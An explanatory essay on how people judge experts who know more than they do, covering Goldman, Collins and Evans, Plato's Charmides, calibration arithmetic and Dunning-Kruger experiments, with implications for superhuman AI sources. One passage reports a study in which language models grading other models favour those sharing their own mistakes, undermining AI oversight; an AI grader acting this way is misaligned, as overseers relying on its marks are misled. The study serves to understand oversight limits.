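# Judging those who know less and those who know more: the asymmetry and its consequences for superhuman sources

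## What kinds of judgement do people make about expertise?

Anyone who relies on a specialist has to decide which one to believe, usually without knowing the field. Suppose a householder needs a hernia operation and is having his bathroom retiled, and has never done either kind of work. To choose a surgeon, he asks his family doctor for a name, reads the surgeon's certificates, notices whether she answers his questions, and hears from a neighbour who was once a nurse on her ward that other doctors send their own relatives to her. To check the tiler, he inspects the work itself, looking along the joints between the tiles. When an uncle tells him to take antibiotics to clear up his flu before the operation, he ignores the advice because he knows that flu is caused by a virus and that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

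The householder is the *judge*, the person or system that assesses how much a source knows. The surgeon and the tiler are *superior sources* because they know more than the judge in the relevant domain. The uncle is not, because he knows less than the judge. An attempt to assess a superior source is an *upward judgement*. A *superhuman source* surpasses the best human experts in at least one domain, as a chess program does at chess.

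### Being an expert and being taken for one

A surgeon's certificates show that other people think she is competent, but whether she is competent is a separate question. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) accordingly defines objective and reputational expertise separately. An expert in the objective sense has more true beliefs about a domain than the vast majority of people, or fewer false ones, or both. The expert must also hold a substantial body of truths, a threshold Goldman admits is vague, because where nearly everyone is badly wrong, a person who avoids a few of the common errors is still no expert. Objective expertise also requires the skill to work out true answers to new questions. Goldman allows a weaker sense of the word for someone who knows the evidence and everybody's opinion of it but is largely wrong on the main questions of the field. A reputational expert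 is someone widely believed to be an expert in the objective sense.

A person's reputation may not match their expertise. Grundmann's examples in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same short title, are the unrecognised genius and the charlatan. Grundmann also sees problems with defining expertise by the truth of a person's beliefs. Someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything will hold very few false beliefs, but is no expert. A harder case is Max, who cannot do any advanced mathematics but has a close friend, a world-famous mathematician, who answers whatever he asks. Max can acquire true mathematical beliefs more or less at will, but he is plainly not a mathematician. This leads Grundmann towards a definition based on the evidence a person holds and the skill to reason from it. Max would still be a good source for a judge who only wanted the right answer.

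The sociologist Harry Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, drops truth from the definition of an expert. Experts often disagree, he argues, and an analyst who defines them as the people who are right must settle their disputes before knowing whom to study. On his account, people become experts by joining a specialist group through long contact with it. Two physicists can then contradict each other and both be experts, and astrology counts as an expertise like any other. This definition works for sociology but doesn't help the householder who needs a hernia repair that lasts, and Goldman's sense is better for any question about who *knows more*. Collins also explains how people acquire expertise, which bears directly on who can judge it.

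### Doing the work and speaking its language

Collins holds that most expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts could not write it down and newcomers pick it up only by spending time among them. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field, such as surgery or tiling. It doesn't require a certificate, and the standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose knowledge of their flocks bore on how to manage grazing land after the Chernobyl fallout. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in a field's language, gained by long contact with its practitioners, without the ability to do its work. Collins and Robert Evans made this distinction the starting point of their theory in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002).

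Collins had himself in mind. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and he twice took a test of how well he had learned to talk about their field. A physicist in the field set technical questions, which Collins and a practising gravitational-wave physicist answered quickly and without looking anything up. Other physicists in the field then tried to guess which answers were whose, and Collins did better than the real physicist. On the second occasion, markers graded the answers instead. Collins came close to the panel of gravitational-wave physicists and clearly beat panels of other physicists and of non-physicists. He describes the ability as "walking the talk". He thinks someone who has never ridden a bicycle, but has spent long enough among fluent cyclists, could say everything about riding that a rider could say and still be unable to ride.

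The result is striking, but the test measured only whether a person with this fluency could pass for an insider, not whether they could tell a good physicist from an outstanding one.

Reading alone does not take anyone this far. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide written for the Australian parliament, describes the lower levels of Collins and Evans's ladder of expertise. Beer-mat knowledge is enough to answer a quiz question. Popular understanding comes from newspapers and popular books and supports simple inferences, such as the householder's conclusion about antibiotics. Primary source knowledge comes from research papers, which are so difficult that getting through them feels like mastery, but a reader with no contacts in the field cannot tell whether they were the right papers to read.

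The upper boundary, between interactional and contributory expertise, is less settled. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited, Part II*, concede that they still cannot say how to draw it in literary criticism. Peer reviewers are also hard to classify, since they seem to work mainly from interactional expertise yet clearly contribute to the science. Collins and his colleagues find this philosophically irritating but harmless in practice. It may matter more to anyone asking who can judge whom, since critics and reviewers judge other people's work professionally.

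### Five ways of judging an expert

Collins and Evans set out the full scheme in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They call the ability to judge other people's expertise *meta-expertise*. A psychiatrist who reviewed the book, under the same title, had faced the problem of how to tell who is a good surgeon when reviewing the work of fellow physicians. The book describes five kinds of meta-expertise.

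*Ubiquitous discrimination* is everyday social judgement of whom to trust. Any competent member of a society has it, from years of dealing with neighbours, salespeople and politicians. The householder uses it when he watches how the surgeon responds to his questions. It can also draw on more than a person's manner. Thomas and Buckmaster mention people who could never assess the film of the Moon landings but who reject the hoax story because they know how hard it would be to keep up such a fiction.

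*Local discrimination* means judging experts through special knowledge of their circumstances, practices or past conduct, again without assessing the technical content. The former nurse has such knowledge about the surgeon. The people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant also had it, and had learned to be wary of the plant's official reassurances.

The householder judging his bathroom floor is using *technical connoisseurship*. He could not do the work himself, but he can judge it because he is familiar with its use and with the conventions for judging it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's outline of the book, gives the original wording as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". An architect who has never laid a tile can recommend tiles on the same basis.

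*Downward discrimination* means using one's own technical understanding, even if limited, to identify those who know still less, as the householder does with his uncle. Finally, *referred expertise* is expertise from one field applied indirectly in another, as when a physicist takes charge of building a telescope.

### Which way each judgement can point

Collins and Evans divide the five kinds of judgement into two groups. Ubiquitous and local discrimination begin with a social judgement about whom to believe and end in a technical conclusion. For example, someone might conclude that a hernia needs an operation because the surgeon seems straightforward and her colleagues trust her. Collins and Evans call this transmutation, and a technical conclusion reached this way is a *transmuted judgement*. Connoisseurship, downward discrimination and referred expertise form the other group, in which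 the judge uses some understanding of the subject itself.

The outline of the book labels the transmuted group "omni-directional" and the technical group "down-directional". A social judgement requires no knowledge of hernias, so people can make one about a source who knows much more or much less than they do. The householder can study the manner of a quack, an average surgeon or the best surgeon in the country, though he may learn nothing useful from it. A technical judgement is limited by what the judge understands. The householder can see that his uncle is wrong because he knows a fact that his uncle doesn't, but he has no such fact to help him judge between two surgeons.

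People whose job is to question experts describe the same limit. In interviews for a Reuters Institute (2026) paper on journalism, the media scholar Zvi Reich said that expertise can only be evaluated from the top down, and the science journalist Kai Kupferschmidt said that five years of studying molecular biomedicine did not equip him to evaluate a top-class virologist from that position. Kupferschmidt's scientific training makes his remark more telling than the same complaint from a general reporter.

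### What changed in 2016

Collins, Evans and their colleague Martin Weinel returned to the scheme with the narrower question of who can contribute to the *technical* side of a public decision, as distinct from the political side, where every citizen has a say. They moved several entries as a result.

Collins and colleagues now consider ubiquitous discrimination too unreliable to count as a technical contribution. Local discrimination can count, but only in unusual cases, typically when a whistle-blower reveals that people have not done the technical work honestly and the experts then throw out the data. They divide referred expertise into two kinds. *Technical referred expertise* carries real technical knowledge from one field into another, and requires at least interactional expertise in the new field. *Referred discrimination* is what an experienced manager of scientists has. Such a manager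 has learned that the champion of an approach will often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that rival ideas cannot work, and knows when to discount the claim. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this is an understanding of scientists and not of a science, so it seems generous to keep it separate from the transmuted judgements, as they do.

The revised scheme also includes *domain-specific discrimination*, the social judgements that specialists make about one another. Gravitational-wave physicists deciding whether to believe a colleague's result considered, among other things, the colleague's honesty as a former working partner, previous failures, nationality and the prestige of the university. The two groups of judgements therefore overlap in practice, since scientists with full technical command of a subject still rely on social signs when they assess their peers. Collins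 and colleagues think that scientific disputes would not end without these signs.

In the revision, downward discrimination is more modest than its name suggests. Collins and colleagues give the example of a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Seeing the mistake takes very little knowledge of science. They suggest that participants in a technical debate make judgements like this when they decide that a claim is not worth pursuing, even outside their own speciality. Such judgements set a minimum level of understanding for taking part, but they don't rank the people who meet it, so they can't help someone choose between two surgeons.

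Connoisseurship fits the scheme worst. It belongs to the group of judgements that rest on technical understanding, which people are supposed to make about those who know less than they do. But people commonly use connoisseurship to judge those who do the work better than they could, as when a householder inspects a tiler's joints. One could rescue the scheme by narrowing the domain to the finished floor, about which the householder may know as much as the tiler does. That works for the joints he can see, but not for the waterproofing underneath.

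Collins and colleagues instead call connoisseurship a "hybrid", because consumers' preferences are part of what a technology is. People who use cars and computers help to decide what a good car or computer is, so when they judge the product they also partly set the standard. This explains why users' judgements should be heard, but not the direction of the judgement. It also hardly applies to surgery, where a patient's preferences do not determine whether the repair will hold.

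### What a novice has to go on

Goldman considers a novice judge who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the domain, or none firm enough to use. The novice therefore cannot use calibration, a method that experts apply to each other and that Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *direct calibration*, a judge rates a source by comparing its answers with the judge's own. In *indirect calibration*, the judge rates a source by the opinions of others whom the judge has already rated directly. A surgeon can use both kinds on a colleague, but a novice can use neither because both start from opinions about surgery that he does not have. A related term, *conditional independence*, is used in weighing several opinions together. Two sources have it when they agree only because each responds to the truth, and not because one follows the other or because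 they share errors.

The householder can check some statements for himself but not others. A statement is *esoteric* to a judge who cannot establish whether it is true, and *exoteric* to one who can. Goldman notes that a statement can be esoteric because the novice does not understand the words, or because the novice understands them but cannot check the claim. "You need a preperitoneal mesh" may be esoteric to the householder for the first reason. "Without an operation this will be twice the size by next summer" is esoteric for the second, but only until next summer, when he will be able to look. Goldman uses the prediction of an eclipse to show that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a standpoint.

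Suppose, then, that two surgeons disagree about whether to operate at all. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might give the householder a reason to trust one of them over the other, without claiming that the list is complete:

- He can follow the arguments that each surgeon gives for her own view and against her rival's.
- He can find out whether other surgeons agree with one side or the other.
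- He can turn to "meta-experts", people who appraise the experts themselves, including the institutions that awarded their credentials.
- He can look for interests or biases that either surgeon has in the question.
- He can examine each surgeon's track record.

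## Why is it harder to judge someone who knows more than you?

The householder has to rely on indirect evidence because, unlike another surgeon, he cannot check whether what the two surgeons say about hernias is true. Goldman traces this problem to an early dialogue in which Plato asks whether anyone but a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender.

### Plato's doctor and the pretender

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates and a companion, Critias, are trying to define temperance. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself and the lack of it. Such a science would be well worth having. People who had it could find out who knows what and hand every task to someone competent, and households and states would run without mistakes. Socrates argues that the science of science could not do this, and he takes medicine as his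 example:

1. Each science differs from the others by its subject. Medicine is the science of health and disease.
2. Someone who understands only knowledge in general can tell, at most, that a man has some science or other. He cannot tell that it is medicine.
3. To find that out, he must examine the man on cases of health and disease, and ask whether what the man says about them is true and what he does is right.
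4. Nobody can settle either question without knowing medicine.
5. Therefore only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender.

Socrates extends the conclusion to every craft, saying that "one will only distinguish one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can". He suggests that the science of science might still bring smaller advantages. People who had it might learn other subjects more easily, see everything more clearly, and question others more surely about subjects they had already learned.

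The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A patient may need medical knowledge to tell whether what a doctor says is true, but can sometimes see for himself whether the treatment worked. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher Nguyen gives the example of a car that would not start until a mechanic worked on it. He calls a domain *obvious* if an average adult can recognise success in it, and *subtle* if only experts can. Medicine lies in between, since many patients get better without help and some die in the care of excellent doctors.

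The third step is also open to doubt, because Socrates assumes that the examination has to be about health and disease. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror can find out whether each witness was there and have their eyesight tested without having an opinion about who did it. The way people talk also gives others some evidence of how much they know. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, evaluators read image descriptions written by pairs of people and guessed which of the two knew more, as measured by 30 multiple-choice questions. They were right 65% of the time after one description from each person and 74% after twelve. Someone who had seen the pair's results on half of the questions could have predicted who did better on the other half only 79% of the time,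 so the evaluators did rather well. But the quiz tested general knowledge, which every evaluator has some of, and picking the better of two ordinary people is easier than picking the better of two specialists.

So Plato's conclusion is hard to fault, but it applies only to a judge who has only the content of what the doctor says and does to go on, and who cannot see how the treatment turns out.

### Finding an answer and recognising one

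Plato treats medicine as something a person either knows or doesn't, but knowledge comes in degrees, and that makes it harder to judge someone who knows more than you than someone who knows less. A first-year medical student can expose a pretender who thinks the liver is on the left, but can't tell which of two senior doctors is better at diagnosis.

The usual modern explanation is that recognising a right answer takes largely the same skill as finding one. Someone who cannot work out the correct dose of a drug will not be able to tell whether somebody else has got it right. *Dunning Kruger Effect*, a chapter on people's ignorance of their own ignorance, calls this a double burden, because the gaps in knowledge that lead people into mistakes also prevent them from seeing that others are choosing more wisely. The idea is best known from Kruger and Dunning's experiments on how people rate themselves,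 but it applies equally to how they rate others. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of that research, uses the term "flawed evaluator" and concludes that most people fail to recognise genius and superior ideas, and that organisations have trouble spotting their most expert members.

In a talk printed as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the psychologist David Dunning describes how his group showed people scientific headlines, such as one stating that pure alcohol has more calories than fat, and showed other people the same headlines reversed. If people had no leaning either way, the shares who called each version true would average 50%. The averages were mostly well above that, so people tend to accept what they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. If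 knowledge helps mainly by giving people grounds to reject claims, that explains why it is easier to judge someone who knows less than you, and why the householder could dismiss his uncle's advice but finds both surgeons plausible.

The skills of finding and checking an answer overlap only partly, because some answers, such as the combination to a lock, are much easier to check than to find. The overlap is greatest in what Nguyen calls subtle domains. He says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage by looking at it. The worst cases are what he calls *cognitive islands*, subjects that offer outsiders no test of success and have no links to another subject that does. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

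### Rating a source by agreement

A judge who has her own opinions can use calibration, either directly or through others she has already rated. In both cases, she rates a source higher the more often its answers match hers, so her mistakes distort the rating.

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no questions run from easy to hard, and that each person gets every question right up to some point and every question after it wrong. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong have given the same answer. If the judge scores 70, a source who scores 50 agrees with her on 80 questions, the first 50, which both get right, and the last 30, which both get wrong. A source who scores 90 also agrees with her on 80, the first 70 and the last 10. She cannot tell from the number of agreements alone which source knows much less than she does and which knows much more.

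The judge does even worse when both sources know more than she does. She agrees with a source who scores 80 on 90 questions, but with a source who scores 95 on only 75, so the better source looks worse to her. The number of agreements shows how far a source's score is from her own, but not whether it is higher or lower. She would give the highest rating to a source who made exactly the same mistakes as she does.

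Now suppose that the errors are independent, so that the judge's mistake on a question makes the source's mistake no more or less likely. If the judge is right with probability *p* and the source with probability *q*, both are right with probability *pq* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). They agree in either case, so the probability of agreement is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

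Each extra point of accuracy in the source changes the agreement by 2*p* − 1 points. This is positive whenever *p* is above one half, so better sources agree with the judge more often and the order is preserved. For a judge who scores 70, the two assumptions give these results:

| Source's score | Agreements if everyone misses the hardest questions | Expected agreements if errors are independent |
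|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 58 |
| 80 | 90 | 62 |
| 90 | 80 | 66 |
| 95 | 75 | 68 |

Even with independent errors, the sources' rates of agreement with the judge understate the difference in their accuracy. Sources scoring 80 and 95 are 15 points apart in accuracy but only 6 points apart in agreement with the judge. Over 100 questions, chance alone would put the two in the wrong order nearly one time in ten, or about one time in three for a judge who scores only 55.

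The two assumptions give opposite results because they change how well the judge does on the questions where the sources differ. Only these questions affect her ranking, since when two sources give the same answer, she agrees with both or with neither. She generally ranks the sources correctly if she does better than chance on the questions where they differ. If everyone misses the hardest questions, the sources scoring 80 and 95 differ only on questions 81 to 95, and she gets all of those wrong. If errors are independent, the sources differ on questions throughout the test, and she gets about 70% of them right.

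A third possibility, which may be closer to ordinary experience, is that the judge knows the answers to the easiest 70 questions and guesses the rest. She will agree on about 85 questions with anyone who knows at least those 70, whether they know 75 answers or all 100. Someone who knows only the easiest 50 and guesses the rest will agree with her on about 75. She can therefore rank people who know less than she does, but she can't distinguish among those who know more.

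Noticing where the disagreements fall helps the judge a little. In the first version of the example, the source who scores 50 contradicts her on questions she finds fairly easy, and the source who scores 90 contradicts her on questions she finds hard. If she has a good sense of which questions are which, she can tell the inferior source from the superior one. But she still needs some reason to think that a person who contradicts her on a hard question is right, since someone who is confident but ignorant would contradict her there too.

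Indirect calibration raises the limit on whom you can judge but doesn't remove it. If errors are independent, an adviser who scores 80 out of 100 distinguishes between other sources 1.5 times as sharply as a judge who scores 70, so asking the adviser helps. But if everyone misses the hardest questions, that adviser agrees with a source who scores 75 on 95 questions and with one who scores 95 on only 85, and will recommend the less accurate source.

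### Where real mistakes fall

Some evidence favours the optimistic assumption. Argenziano (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, argues, from mathematics and simulations, that people whose yes-or-no decisions resemble other people's tend to be more accurate. The prediction held in large datasets on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. This suggests that errors in these fields are independent enough for agreement to be informative. But this test is easier than the householder's, because it compares each person with many others, whose separate mistakes partly cancel out, rather than with a single weaker judge.

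*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments on single judges, with 360 people in the final analysis. Participants got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose which one to consult. In one task, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and the software adjusted the difficulty until they were right about 71% of the time, much like the judge in the example. People could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones even when nobody told them the right answers, as the formula predicts, but without that feedback they also leaned towards advisers who tended to agree with them. Given a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the preferences of those who did not varied widely. Jaquiery and Yeung point out that agreement indicates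 accuracy only if judge and adviser do not share biases and the adviser is not tailoring the advice to please.

People share biases, so on some questions most of them are wrong in the same way. One question in Patton and Dunning is which season it is in the United States when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Most respondents chose summer and only 15% chose the correct answer, winter, but on average respondents were about 80% sure of their answers. A judge who believes the answer is summer will find that most of her neighbours agree with her and astronomers don't. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, her *p* is below one half, so 2*p* − 1 is negative and the ranking is reversed, even if she does well on the subject as a whole.

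Language models also share mistakes, and researchers have measured how far. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often they would be if their errors were independent, which is the formula above:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

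A value of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. In the invented example where everyone misses the hardest questions, the judge and the source scoring 80 have an observed agreement of 0.90 and an expected agreement of 0.62, so *k* is 0.74. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives to each option.

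Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' written answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the marked models' accuracy. One marker, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family above Llama-3.1-70B (71% correct against 67%), although the smaller model had done worse on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations among models of that time, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes them. But if the pattern holds, agreement between capable models is weaker evidence than it appears.

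Most real subjects probably involve both independent and shared errors. Radiologists who are tired at different times of day will make independent mistakes, while a misleading textbook will lead a whole generation of them to make the same one. The questions on which two superior sources disagree also tend to be the hard ones, where a weaker judge is most likely to be guessing or to hold a common misconception. For two superhuman sources, these are questions that the best human experts get wrong or cannot answer, so calibration against human opinion is least reliable on the questions where it is needed.

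### Can a judge rate anyone above herself?

A further worry about direct calibration is that a judge who rates others by whether they agree with her seems unable to rate anyone above herself, because every disagreement counts against the other person. Nguyen calls this the *agreement problem*. It would mean that an expert on a cognitive island could recognise peers but never superiors.

Nguyen replies that a judge can also notice how an agreement came about. He imagines an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered opinions with new arguments. He usually finds the arguments better than his own and changes his mind. The two end up agreeing, but the better arguments always come from the adviser, which is a reason to think the adviser knows more. In another case, a friend shares his moral intuitions but explains them far better than he can. In a third, a friend points out details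 in a work of art that he had missed and finds important once he sees them.

These cases show that people can rate someone above themselves, but each depends on the judge being able to see the point once somebody has shown it to her. If two sources are both so far ahead that she cannot follow either, she has nothing to compare. The cases also depend on her starting from roughly sound opinions. Nguyen concludes, with moderate pessimism, that on a cognitive island someone with poor judgement will choose poor advisers, who will then confirm and deepen the original mistakes. He calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

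If a subject is subtle but not an island, an outsider can still judge its experts through indirect calibration. Nguyen cannot assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and he can see that their reactors work. This gives him reason to trust physicists as a group, and some reason to trust how they rank one another.

### What should a weaker judge do with her own disagreement?

Suppose the householder has somehow established that a surgeon is much better informed than he is. She recommends an operation, but he still thinks he doesn't need one. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's other reasons, not just be added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she took this idea from Joseph Raz's "pre-emption thesis" and that it has since drawn much criticism.

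The main argument for replacement is accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and a source 90%, with independent errors. In 100 questions they disagree on about 34, and the source is right on 27 of those and the judge on 7. If the judge always defers, she gets 90 right answers. If she keeps her own answer in every fifth disagreement, with no way to tell when she is right, she gets about 86. Any such compromise gives her fewer right answers than always deferring.

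*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites similar findings from visual perception and cancer diagnosis that when a group's members differ greatly in skill, their pooled decisions are worse than those of the best member alone. In the example, a majority vote between the source and two judges who score 70 would be right about 87% of the time if all their errors were independent. But a majority vote gives everyone the same weight, and hardly anyone who favours weighing thinks a layperson's view should count as much as an expert's.

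The case for weighing the judge's own view is that it can still be evidence, even when it should never decide the matter. With the same two people, the source is right in 95% of the cases where they agree and in only 79% of those where they disagree. A judge who discards her own opinion and is always 90% confident in the source is too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. This matters if she has to decide whether to pay for a second opinion.

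This argument also depends on where the errors fall. If everyone misses the hardest questions, the judge who scores 70 out of 100 and the source who scores 90 disagree only on the 20 questions that are too hard for her but not for the source. The source is right on all 20. They agree on the other 80, and both are wrong on 10 of those. Her disagreement should then make her *more* confident in the source. A judge who doesn't know which pattern she faces doesn't know which way to adjust, so replacement is a reasonable rule of thumb for her.

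Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that outperform human experts. It is itself disputed whether such systems can be authorities at all. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, against a recent paper by Boisseau that rejects the comparison with human experts. Lange accepts that some systems qualify because they are reliable and better placed than their users. He grants that replacement is especially attractive with a source that doesn't get tired, but he thinks that three standard objections to it become stronger:

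- An authority may not have considered something that the layperson knows. With an opaque system that is usually right, users may wrongly assume that it has already taken everything into account.
- People can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Lange thinks this is harder to notice with AI because the systems shape what users see and do not show hesitation or self-doubt.
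- Someone who gives up their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing what it was based on has lost her grounds for a belief and gained only a verdict.

The last two objections apply more to a system that returns only a classification than to a language model, which can express doubt and give reasons when asked. But a user may not be able to tell whether those reasons are good.

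Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, in which the user treats the system's output as a weighty reason and combines it with her own. In practice, she should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or when she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

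This is closer to replacement than it sounds, since a user who meets none of the four conditions defers. Some conditions are also harder to meet than others. The householder can easily meet the last one if he remembers a bad reaction to an anaesthetic that is not in his notes. To meet the third, he would have to know that the second authority is about as reliable as the first, which requires ranking authorities who know more than he does, and he finds that difficult.

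Some experimental evidence supports continuing to weigh one's own reasons. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Defenders of replacement can accept this result, because they recommend replacing one's own reasons only when one already has good grounds to consider the source superior. The finding is more of a warning about how readily people defer without first establishing those grounds.

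Lange's most practical point is that a specialist who always defers to the system may gradually lose the skill needed to notice when it has gone wrong. In the formula, the specialist's *p* drifts down towards one half, and she loses the ability to tell a better system from a worse one by comparing their answers with her own.

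## How well do people recognise those who know more, when tested?

If recognising a right answer takes the same skill as finding one, people who are bad at a task should also be bad at telling who is good at it. Psychologists have tested this prediction with grammar, logic puzzles, games and questions from the life sciences. Most results are consistent with it, but it is often unclear whether judges struggled because the source knew more than they did or for some other reason.

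### Grading other people's grammar

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question test of standard written English. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and students decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, they brought back the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 who had scored in the top quarter. Each student received the completed tests of five classmates and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The students were told that the five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class, which was true.

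| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Own average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Correlation between marks given and real scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over the five tests, in marks | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Real position in the class (percentile) | 10th | 89th |
| Own estimate of grammar ability before grading | 67th | 72nd |
| Change in that estimate after grading | none that was significant | upwards |

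A correlation of 1 would mean that a grader's marks rose exactly in line with the real scores, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The weak graders missed the real scores by about 3.5 marks per test and the strong graders by about 1.8.

Neither group graded very accurately. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, someone who knew that the class average was 13.3 and wrote it on all five tests without reading them would have been off by about 11 marks in total. The strong graders did only slightly better than that, and the weak graders did much worse. But the weak graders' marks did rise somewhat with the real scores, so they had some idea of who was better, and part of their error came from the general level or spread of their marks.

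The students then saw their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The weak graders had just read five tests that were mostly better than their own, but still thought they were well above average. The strong graders raised their estimates. They had been nearly right about their own scores but had assumed their classmates found the test as easy as they did, and reading their classmates' answers corrected this.

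The result fits the asymmetry, but it has another possible explanation. The five tests averaged about 13 right answers, so the weak graders were mostly marking tests better than their own, and the strong graders were mostly marking worse ones. The weak graders may have done badly for that reason, or people with poor grammar may mark all grammar tests badly, including those worse than their own. Kruger and Dunning calculated each grader's accuracy over all five tests together, which doesn't separate the two explanations. The sample was also small, and the difference between the correlations only just reached statistical significance.

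### A short lesson in logic

The last experiment in the same paper changed the judges' skill directly. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems of a kind that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is the A and the 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break it.

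Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten problems on average and thought they had solved 5.5. A random half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test rules like those in the problems, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately on average, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students. The trained students in this group also lowered their average estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

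Because the experimenters assigned the training at random, this is the best evidence that poor judges lack knowledge of the task itself, rather than honesty or effort. But the students were marking their own work, and the packet taught them exactly the method they needed. Once they had learned it, they were no longer judging answers beyond their own knowledge. A patient choosing between two surgeons can't reach the surgeons' level by taking a ten-minute course.

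### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Critics have argued that the way researchers analyse the data partly produces the finding that the least skilled overestimate themselves the most. Suppose nobody in a class knows how they did on a test, and everyone guesses that they beat 65% of the others. The bottom quarter, who on average beat 12.5%, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, who on average beat 87.5%, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. Kruger and Dunning's grammar test gave similar results, with the bottom quarter overestimating their rank by 51 points and the top quarter underestimating theirs by 19.

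Regression to the mean and a general tendency to rate oneself above average together produce this pattern. Regression to the mean occurs when two measurements are only loosely related, so that people picked for an extreme value on one are on average less extreme on the other. Kruger and Dunning had considered regression and replied that it should make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong. That reply works against regression alone, but the tendency to rate oneself above average raises everyone's estimates, which widens the error at the bottom and narrows it at the top. An article in Fortune (2023) makes the same point with random scores for 1,154 invented people.

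*Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024) summarises the dispute. Some critics hold that people at every level are equally bad at judging their standing, and that they overestimate it on easy tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. Researchers who corrected for the unreliability of the tests, however, found that the results changed little. Dunning still gives this answer, and said in his 2025 talk that the critics tend to overlook the established literature on such corrections. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, which applies the idea to looks, also cites the peer-grading and training experiments as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. The gap between the top and bottom quarters is weak evidence by itself. The training experiment is more convincing than the other replies to the critics, because the students'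 scores were already fixed when half of them learned to see their mistakes, and regression does not predict that their estimates would then fall.

The objection has little bearing on the accuracy of the peer grading. The graders were estimating other people's scores, so a flattering view of themselves would not have directly affected their accuracy, and the experimenters compared their estimates with the classmates' actual scores. If anything, regression would have made the difference between the groups look smaller. Some students probably fell into the bottom quarter through bad luck on the day, so the two groups differed less in skill than their scores suggest.

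### Spotting the worst and the best

A more direct test of the asymmetry is to show the same judges both very poor and very good work. Dunning describes one in an undated interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. His group gave people a test of logical reasoning, then showed them other students' completed tests, ranging from very bad to perfect, and asked how many answers each student had got right. Nearly everyone recognised the student with 4 right answers out of 20, but people thought the student with all 20 right was average, with 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference. Dunning adds that people agreed on who the poor performers were but not on who the top performers were.

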